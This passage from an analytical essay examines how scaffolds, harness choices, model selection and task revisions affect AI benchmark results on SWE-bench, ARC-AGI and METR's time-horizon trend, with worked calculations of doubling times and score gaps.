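With this much noise, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points. The actual scores spanned 16, so some releases were probably better than others, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores overstates how much better.

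The scaffold may still have improved, even though the trend was not significant. The correlation between release order and score was 0.21, and with 35 releases an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.51. A gain of several points over the whole period would fit the data. The experiment may also have put later releases at a disadvantage, because it limited each attempt to ten minutes and later releases took more steps. Developers may have tuned those releases for newer models than the one tested.

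Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that newer scaffolds are better. The most active scaffold projects publish ten or more releases a week, and users who notice a change often blame the model. Readers of a chart that records the model's version but not the scaffold's can make the same mistake.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures time horizons with its own general-purpose scaffolds, which many people expected to make the results too low. One of these scaffolds is a version of ReAct. The other, Triframe, is more elaborate. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. In February 2026, METR compared these scaffolds with commercial ones by running Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex.

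METR then used the bootstrap, a method that draws many random samples from the results and repeats the calculation on each. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

METR looked into why the commercial scaffolds might have done badly. It corrected some answers that its scoring software had wrongly rejected because of spaces or line breaks. It also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Another possible explanation is that companies build these products for people who check in and reply, while METR's tasks run without anyone present. In some transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex ended by offering to do more work for a user who didn't exist.

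METR tested Codex with GPT-5 but not with GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI had trained for coding, which might work better in Codex. METR also thought small changes to the commercial scaffolds could bring moderate gains.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

A scaffold's benefit depends on what it replaces. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial product with whichever of those two scaffolds seemed to suit the model better. Codex and Claude Code look much stronger when the alternative is a minimal scaffold, as in the *SWE Atlas* comparison. The first good set of tools probably brings most of the gain.

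The effect of changing scaffolds also depends on the model. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores in Wizwand's table differ by only 1.2 points across three scaffolds. If METR had chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores vary by 7.6 points, it might have found a clear difference. METR's result for two models is weak evidence about all the others, although METR also saw no major improvement in earlier trials with three more models.

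The headline figures also differ in how they were selected. Epoch's 11 and 15 points, Starace's 28 and Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 100 are the largest effects among many comparisons, and the largest of many noisy results tends to be too high. METR reported two comparisons and would have published them whatever the outcome. A typical effect is therefore smaller than in the famous examples. Wizwand's table, where the median range is about 3 points, gives a better estimate.

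METR's result wasn't statistically significant, but its test could have missed a moderate improvement because time horizon estimates are uncertain. The result does make a very large benefit unlikely for these two models on these tasks.

### Do rankings survive?

A new scaffold can change which model ranks first only if it affects some models' scores more than others. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes, even when scores become hard to predict. Gundlach and colleagues, however, found that a new scaffold often reorders the models. Both studies draw mainly on data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, so the disagreement looks serious.

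They were answering different questions. Ndzomga wanted to save money by running only part of a test. He chose a subset of tasks using results from some scaffolds, then checked whether scores on that subset could predict the full ranking of agents in a scaffold he had held back. In the best case for each test, the average rank correlation was 0.92. But each agent ran in the same scaffold on the short test as on the full one.

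Ndzomga's method can report a stable ranking even when two models change order between scaffolds. Suppose model P scores 60% and model Q 50% in one scaffold, while P scores 40% and Q 55% in another. A good short test would reproduce both results perfectly, and the method would report a stable ranking even though Q beats P only in the second scaffold.

Gundlach and colleagues measured that second kind of stability. On GAIA, the probability that two models keep their order in another scaffold was only about 58%, not much better than a coin toss. Ndzomga's method reached a correlation of 0.93 on the same test. On CORE-Bench Hard, switching from the test's own scaffold to Claude Code partly reversed the ranking, while on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order mostly survived. Gundlach and colleagues write in the main text that most tests show substantial reordering, but in the appendix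 they write that most pairs of scaffolds preserve the ranking moderately well.

Some of the reordering would happen even between two runs in the same scaffold, because closely matched models can swap places by chance. The leaderboard usually ran each model once, and its version of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 7 points.

Wizwand's table shows the same pattern on 500 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first in every scaffold. Among the other four models, every pair reverses order or ties when mini-SWE-agent replaces SWE-agent, and Sonnet 4.5 falls from second place to last. But those four are less than a point apart in mini-SWE-agent, so their order there means very little. Changing the scaffold usually preserves a large lead but often reorders models within a few points of each other.

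### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

A simple equation shows what a tester measures with a common scaffold and with the best scaffold for each model. On a suitable scale, such as log-odds, write the score of model i in scaffold j as

score = mᵢ + sⱼ + uᵢⱼ

Here m is the general ability of the model, s is the general quality of the scaffold, and u is how well this particular pair works together. If u were always zero, either policy would rank the models correctly and give the same differences between them. The three different gaps between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 suggest that u is not always zero.

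A common scaffold holds s constant, but the comparison still includes u. Using one is right for a company that has already chosen its software and wants to know which model to put in it, as long as the test uses that software. It also makes results easier to reproduce. The SWE-bench team maintains a ranking in which every model runs in the team's own mini agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the new results because they didn't come from the companies that sell the models.

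A common scaffold can still favor some models, because developers may train their models to work with particular tools. Epoch's scaffold includes both a file editor in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's style, so that neither company's models have to work only with unfamiliar tools.

Choosing the best scaffold for each model gives a better estimate of what the model could do if someone used it well. This estimate matters for safety assessments because an attacker or a determined customer won't stop at the default settings. Gundlach and colleagues recommend this policy for measuring maximum ability, and Epoch recommends using leading products such as Claude Code for the same purpose.

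Testers may work harder to find the best scaffold for some models than for others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later edition of the study by Kwa and colleagues, gave o1-preview and o1 a different scaffold because those models struggled with tools in the standard one. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering work on scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others. If most of this effort goes to the newest models, part of the measured progress comes from better testing.

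Taking the best of several scores also inflates the result through luck, as it did on Chatbot Arena. With three equally good scaffolds, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, or up to 1.7 points on a test of 500 tasks. Testers can avoid this by using separate practice tasks to choose the scaffold, as METR does.

A common scaffold separates the models' progress from the scaffolds' in a trend line only if the tester reruns old models whenever the scaffold changes. ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, one under each policy, which is more informative than either alone. Running the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one would also show how much of an improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Ndzomga reports that the leaderboard's median cost for 50 SWE-bench tasks is $163, so most organisations that publish rankings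 can afford this comparison.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer much use for measuring how much new agent software improves a model's score. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent on 1 September 2026, so better agent software could add at most 3 points. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores because, as its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, some tasks are flawed and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

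## ARC-AGI: a preview, its released version, and two scores for one model

Changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to about 15 points. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. Results on the earlier ARC-AGI tests had raised two other problems with counting new models. OpenAI previewed one model and released a different one under the same name, and an independent researcher took the record without training a model.

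### What ARC Prize tests and verifies

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but needs longer chains of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds for one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the aim.

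The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, keeps a leaderboard of verified scores. It verifies only results on hidden tasks because companies' own figures often come from different tasks and prompts, as it pointed out when it launched its verification programme. Under its testing policy of late November 2026, a score comes from a single run that may cost at most $10,000, and the models should be available to the public. Neither limit is absolute, since ARC Prize tested o3 four months before its release, and each of its runs of Astra on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games cost more than $17,000.

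### Two models called o3

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the preview's scores on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks with two amounts of computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) shows that the model released on 16 April 2025 did much worse.

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 score | Tokens per task |
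|---|---|---|
| Preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| Preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | 57 million |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | not given |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | not given |

At high effort, the released model answered 37 of the 100 tasks before the test ended. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the figure off the leaderboard because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of about 30%.

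OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that these were different models. OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for chat and other products. It could read images, but it could not use as much computation per task as the preview. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released model on ARC-AGI directly. ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. Nobody tested these differences one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the 23-point drop.

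The preview's cost per task is less certain than its token count. ARC Prize now puts it at about $27 for the smaller setting and $4,560 for the larger, using the price of o3-pro, a later model. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original price of $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now shows $66,772 for the same 111 million tokens, or $600 per million instead of $60. This suggests that the new figure still uses the o1-pro prices that ARC Prize adopted in March 2025 and replaced elsewhere that December.

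ARC Prize admitted the 75.7% score to its leaderboard because the run cost less than $10,000. At $600 per million tokens, it would have cost about $20,000. A higher assumed price could therefore have disqualified the score, even with the same model and answers.

#### Three places for one point

Suppose that a chart runs from GPT-4o, which scored 5% and came out in May 2024, through o3 to Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize scored at 97.5% in July 2026. Percentages have to slow down as they approach 100, so it is better to measure progress in the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved. The doubling time of the odds between two models is

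months between them / log2(later odds / earlier odds)

With the preview in December, the odds rise from 0.053 to 3.1 in 7.3 months. That is 5.9 doublings, or one every 1.2 months. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Where the chart puts o3 | Points per month, GPT-4o to o3 | Odds double, GPT-4o to o3 | Odds double, o3 to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, preview's 75.7% | 9.7 | every 1.2 months | every 5.2 months |
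| April 2025, released model's 53% | 4.3 | every 2.5 months | every 3.0 months |
| April 2025, preview's 75.7% | 6.4 | every 1.9 months | every 4.2 months |

The first chart shows a burst of progress followed by a fourfold slowdown, while the second shows an almost steady pace. Other models had scored about as well as Opus 5 before July 2026, so the last column understates the pace of later progress, but it does so in all three rows.

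Either of the first two charts can be right. The December preview shows what OpenAI could build and run at that time, and the April release shows what customers could get. The third chart is wrong for both purposes, because it shows a score that the released model didn't achieve and dates OpenAI's result four months late. The mistake is easy to make because someone who looks up "o3" can find the highest score in one place and the release date in another. ARC Prize now calls the earlier model "o3-preview". By June 2026, ARC Prize also warned in notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that results marked "preview" are unofficial and may be based on incomplete testing.

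### A record without a new model

On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced that a system built by Johan Land, an independent researcher, had scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The best single model on the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro, had 54.2%. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a program that has existing models attempt each puzzle many times and then picks among their answers:

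1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 candidate answers. Eight come from a text version of the puzzle, ten from a picture of it, and eleven from code that the model writes to transform the grid.
2. If the early candidates agree, the program skips the rest to save money.
3. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads the reasoning behind all the candidates together and chooses the two most promising answers. It may also combine ideas from several candidates into a new answer.
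4. A judge's first choice earns two points and its second choice one. The two answers with the most points become the two guesses that the test allows.

The judges are there because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On one public puzzle, 12 candidates had the same wrong grid and 8 had another, but the judges' choices included the only correct answer.

Land's records for the public puzzles show roughly where the gain comes from. The system got 128 of 167 test grids right. A simple vote among the candidates would have got 120, the judges' choices added 7, and their combined answers added 1, so the judges added about 5 percentage points. On the hidden puzzles, GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9%, about 20 points below the system. If the judges helped as much there, they account for about a quarter of that lead, and having many different candidates accounts for the rest.

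Having many candidates is expensive. Land's system cost $38.99 per task on the hidden puzzles, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 alone at $1.90. Some of this probably paid for failed requests to OpenAI's service, since the public run cost $19.69 per task. Spending more doesn't fully explain the score, because GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored only 1.3 points higher. The variety of candidates seems to have helped too. Of the 130 public test grids that all 29 candidates attempted, 15 had correct answers from only one of the three kinds (text, picture or code).

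A cleaner test would give GPT-5.2 the same budget, with 29 attempts in a single format and the same judges. Land did not run it, and a full run cost about $2,400. Every network in the system already existed, so on the available evidence the result is progress in methods rather than models, and those methods needed a lot of extra spending to work.

Land names Gemini 3 Pro, at 54.0%, as one of the two best standalone models, but that leaderboard entry is for a system that the company Poetiq built around the model. Google's own best entry in Land's table was a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, at 45.1%. The verified system also differed slightly from the one in the paper. To protect the hidden puzzles, ARC Prize used a privacy setting that disabled OpenAI's tools, so GPT-5.2 could not test and repair its code.

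Days after Land's announcement, reports put an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6%. On a chart that includes only models, the record jumps from 54.2% to 84.6%. A chart that also includes systems shows Land's 72.9% in between, but that record lasts only a few days if the chart uses announcement dates. Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, so a chart that uses submission dates would show the record 50 days earlier.

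It isn't obvious that Deep Think should count as a model and Land's program as a system. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that companies may use their own tools behind the interface, where outsiders can't see them. If a company ran a search like Land's on its own servers, the leaderboard would list the result under the model's name. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas to move from outsiders' scaffolds into companies' scaffolds and eventually into the models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and was later built into o1.

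Practice on similar puzzles may also explain some of the models' progress. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC-AGI's convention for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. Even so, models had clearly overtaken Land's system by July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the hidden puzzles.

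### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same GPT-6 Astra weights.

The lower score, 62.7%, comes from the Standard harness, ARC Prize's name for its minimal scaffold. The model sees the game and replies with a move. It can add notes to its reply and read them on later turns, but its private reasoning disappears after each move. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced 99.9%, saves the private reasoning between moves in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

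OpenAI had argued for these two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again before every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Saving the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

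Sol's official score on the hidden games was 7.8%, which isn't directly comparable with the 38.3% because the two sets of games differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's paper calls the public games easier, but its later testing policy calls them harder. Sol's two scores in the official scaffold are consistent with the paper's description.

Astra's scores allow a direct comparison on the hidden games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
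|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Of the two famous scores, 62.7% was at max effort and 99.9% was at high effort. At the same effort, the gap between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points. Effort hardly changes the score in the Provider Adapter harness, and even the lowest score there is 34 points above the best one in the Standard harness. The better results also cost less. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

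#### A common interface or the customer's product

ARC Prize considers Standard scores comparable because every company's model gets the same interface. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. When it designed the test, it worried about scaffolds that contain human knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. In July, before Astra came out, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a custom-built system with a score of 100% on the public games.

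That worry doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter harness, which contains no strategies for the games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the harness uses documented features any developer can call. OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and Codex, so 99.9% is the better guide for a customer who wants to know what Astra can do in normal use. The Standard harness isn't entirely neutral, because it removes reasoning that OpenAI trained its models to keep, while the people who set the human baseline could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

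A ranking that used each provider's own features would still partly compare the providers' software. But a common interface can also favour some models, as with coding scaffolds. After OpenAI's July post, The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

#### From 0.50% in March

An ARC-AGI-3 score isn't the share of games solved. For each level that a model completes, it earns

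min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the model used. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline therefore earns 25%. Later levels have more weight, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the model completed.

ARC Prize stops a model after about five times the human number of moves, so a completed level earns at least about 1/25, or 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in total, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. Astra had to complete at least five eighths of them to reach 62.7%. The weighted share of completed levels therefore rose at least about fivefold between March and September, in the same scaffold and with both models at max effort.

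By September, customers could assemble a system that completed nearly every level about as efficiently as people, as the 99.9% score shows. It's unclear how much of the progress since March came from the model, because ARC Prize's March results include no score with the Provider Adapter's features. If those features had tripled Opus 4.6's score, as they nearly did for Sol, it would have been 1.5%, and most of the increase since then would still have come from the model. But the Duke result shows that a scaffold can have a far larger effect on some games, so Opus 4.6's score with those features could have been much higher.

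A worse comparison spread when Astra launched. The Next Web traces how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

Even two scores from the Standard harness may not be fully comparable. Claude Opus 5 set the previous record of 30.2% in late July, but ARC Prize tested it only at high effort because the testing window was short. Astra's best score is 32.5 points higher, while its score at high effort is 24.6 points higher. Effort labels aren't exactly equivalent across companies, but 24.6 points is the fairer estimate of the gain in those six weeks.

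ARC Prize now reports results for both scaffolds under separate labels. For OpenAI's models, the Provider Adapter results begin at 99.9%, which leaves almost no room for a successor to improve. The Standard results can still rise by 37 points, so they will be more useful for measuring further progress, even if fewer customers use a model that way.

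## METR's time horizons: which models are on the trend line

METR's time-horizon chart has far fewer points than most leaderboards, so adding or dropping a single model can change the growth rate it shows. When METR revised the chart in January 2026, it rescored fewer than half of its models, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of that drop came from changes to the tasks rather than from the shorter list of models.

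### From human times to a time horizon

METR measures each model in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note.
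2. The model attempts every task on its own in six separate runs. Software marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

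For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later edition of METR's original study, puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes, so β is almost exactly 1. The curve then gives the model a one in three chance of completing a two-hour task and a one in five chance of completing a four-hour task.

These chances are averages over different tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks come in families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, which makes a family of 16 count as much as four unrelated tasks.

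METR fits the curves one model at a time. It uses release dates only in the last stage, when it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons.

### How a model gets onto the chart

Before a model can appear on the chart, METR has to decide to test it. METR tries to cover notable releases and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks from autonomous AI, but it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

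Staff then use practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the model, fix faults unrelated to its ability, and run the full set of tasks. This takes at least one or two weeks. METR publishes the result once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable, so models that companies use only internally don't appear. METR fits the trend line only to models that set a new record, which it calls state-of-the-art models.

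METR sometimes adds a model to its chart months after the model's release. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, but METR added neither until February 2026. Because the chart dates each point by the model's release, a trend fitted in January could change a month later without any new release.

METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models it had not measured. Leaving out GPT-5.5 could affect the trend itself, since GPT-5.5 Pro set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index that April. By autumn, more models were missing. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that the plot ended with Claude Mythos, which METR had added in May from an early checkpoint. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had all come out but were not on the plot.

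METR released an updated plot on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Scores from the new tasks can't simply extend the old line, for reasons the January revision had already made clear.

### The revision of January 2026

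In January, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests.

The list of models shrank at the same time, from 33 with old scores to 14 with new ones. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been so far behind the leading models at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR kept o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the list only because it had run them on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them.

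| | Old version | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Models | 33 | 14 |
| State-of-the-art models | 17 | 11 |
| Doubling time, whole period | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but the growth rate is 26% higher. Horizons grow by a factor of 4.6 per year in the old fit and 6.9 in the new one.

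METR attributes the change mainly to the tasks. The new platform made little difference. On the new suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower horizons for the earlier models and higher ones for the later models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

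The published scores allow a check. Six models that set records since 2023 have both an old and a new score in METR's announcement: the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three others set records on the old suite but got no new score in January: Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. (Together with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, these would account for the whole drop from 17 state-of-the-art models to 11.) Fitting a line to each list gives these doubling times:

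| Records in the fit | Old scores | January scores |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 178 days | – |
| The six that METR rescored | 172 days | 137 days |

Dropping the three models shortens the doubling time by about 6 days, and rescoring the other six shortens it by another 35. METR's own fits also include models from 2024, so the exact split would differ in those fits, but the tasks clearly affect the doubling time much more than the list of models does.

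METR points out that the new figure of 131 days lies within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, though only barely. As METR acknowledges, that interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. But 155 of the 228 tasks carried over from the old suite, some with changes, so the shift of 34 days is larger than it looks against the interval.

### Old scores in a new line

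The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days because METR combined old and new results. It had no January scores for models from before 2023, so it used its older scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the January scores for later models.

A point's effect on the slope depends on its distance from the average date, so the oldest models have the most influence, and their scores could not change. The score of the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, changed by only 11%. The GPT-4 versions' scores changed much more, but these models lie close to the average date and hardly affect the slope. The unchanged 196 days is therefore weak evidence about whether the new tasks matter. It is compatible with the faster growth that METR found after 2023, because the line is also fitted to the slower early period.

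The oldest points on the trend line also have problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when METR did its first study. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that METR tested later replacements and plotted their scores at the original models' release dates. Combining one model's score with another's release date would be misleading for o3, where the two models turned out to differ a lot. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR had no better option and relied on OpenAI's claim that the replacements performed equally well. GPT-2 can read too little text at once to run in METR's scaffold, so METR gave it a score of zero on every task outside a set of very short ones.

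### Choosing the starting model

Someone who wants a quick growth rate may skip the fit and compare two models, as with the ARC-AGI scores. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in 273 days. That is 2.42 doublings, or one every 113 days. Other starting points give quite different answers, using METR's January scores:

| Starting model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | Doubling time to Opus 4.5 |
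|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | Mar 2023 | 3.5 | 151 days |
| GPT-4, November version | Nov 2023 | 3.6 | 116 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 | 113 days |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 121 | 158 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 112 days |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 | 188 days |

(These scores predate a statistical correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.)

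All six comparisons end at the same model and the same score. o3 and GPT-5 had high scores for their dates, which leaves less growth for the remaining months, but progress didn't slow down between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. The shortest comparison, from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, is the least reliable. GPT-5's 95% interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes. At 117 minutes, the doubling time would be 75 days, and at 480 there would be no growth. The real uncertainty is smaller, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts both models' scores in the same direction.

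METR's trend includes only models that set a record, so it leaves out Claude Opus 4, which came out five weeks after o3 but scored 101 minutes against o3's 121. Starting from Opus 4 instead of o3 would shorten the doubling time from 158 days to 112. Yet the intervals for the two models overlap almost completely, so the data don't show which was better. But adding Opus 4 to a line fitted to the six rescored records changes the doubling time only from 137 days to 138.

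News reports can add to the confusion by mixing up doubling times measured over different periods. The original study found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but Newsroom America states that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. That figure is close to the later estimate for the period since 2023.

### What the confidence intervals leave out

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that draws random task families, then tasks within them, then runs of each task. The interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. It shows how much the estimate might change with other tasks and other runs of the same models, but not with a different list of models.

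Leaving out one model at a time gives a rough idea of how much the choice of models could change the doubling time. The fit to all six rescored records gives 137 days. Without the March version of GPT-4 it falls to 112, and without the November version it rises to 151. Leaving out any of the other four changes it by less than three days. METR's full list has more points, so its trend should be steadier, but much still depends on how a chart treats these two 2023 versions of GPT-4.

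Resampling models properly would mean drawing from all the models METR has tested and then picking the records again. For example, Claude Opus 4 becomes a record in a sample without o3. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* resamples models as one of its checks on how the forecast could vary, and finds that tasks and runs contribute most of the uncertainty. That result concerns the long trend. The study expresses much less confidence in its 2024–2025 trend, which includes only six models.

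*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding software, gives bands for when AI might reach a week-long or year-long horizon. It computes them by resampling the models 10,000 times with the tasks held fixed, while METR resamples the tasks instead. The paper's bands therefore omit the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, and a complete interval would have to resample both tasks and models.

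Models from the same company aren't independent either. They may share a base model, training data and methods, so two of them add less information than two models from different companies. Resampling whole developers would account for this, but the six records come from only two: OpenAI's four give a doubling time of 135 days, and Anthropic's two give 113. That leaves almost nothing to resample, so the calculation could show only that there is little evidence about the rest of the industry. Resampling also can't account for models METR never measured, such as GPT-5.5.

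Another exclusion affects the newest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the January suite, and posted that warning on the day it added Mythos Preview. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out every model above 16 hours and describes this as METR's own fitting rule. The rule is sensible for a test that has run out of hard tasks, but it excludes models based on their measured scores. If several models have true horizons near 16 hours, the rule drops those that scored high by luck while keeping those that scored low by luck, so the fitted trend will be too slow. The trend would also miss any real acceleration beyond 16 hours.

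### Too few long tasks

Many objections concern the long tasks, which largely determine the scores of recent models. The January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and only 5 of them have a measured human time. In a METR reply to critics, one of the study's lead authors concedes that the suite has too few long tasks and says that Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. He argues that the slope of the trend matters more than any single horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time.

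The reply also reports an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that is harder to answer. He pointed out that if METR systematically misjudges the length of its long tasks, it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025, because those tasks mainly affect the estimates for recent models.

A research note that METR published in March 2026 estimates that 80% of experts' task-length estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates in such noisy data tend to be too long, which raises the horizons of the best models. The note's rough correction for this lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but barely changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The doubling time between o3 and Opus 4.6 would then rise from about 115 days to 154. The correction is very uncertain, according to the note, and the true reduction could be anywhere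 from nothing to 60%.

A trend over many models and several years is much steadier than its last step or two, so this result can hold even though ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that uncertainty about human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%. Both results support using the chart for the long-run rate and distrusting claims that the pace has changed in the past few months.

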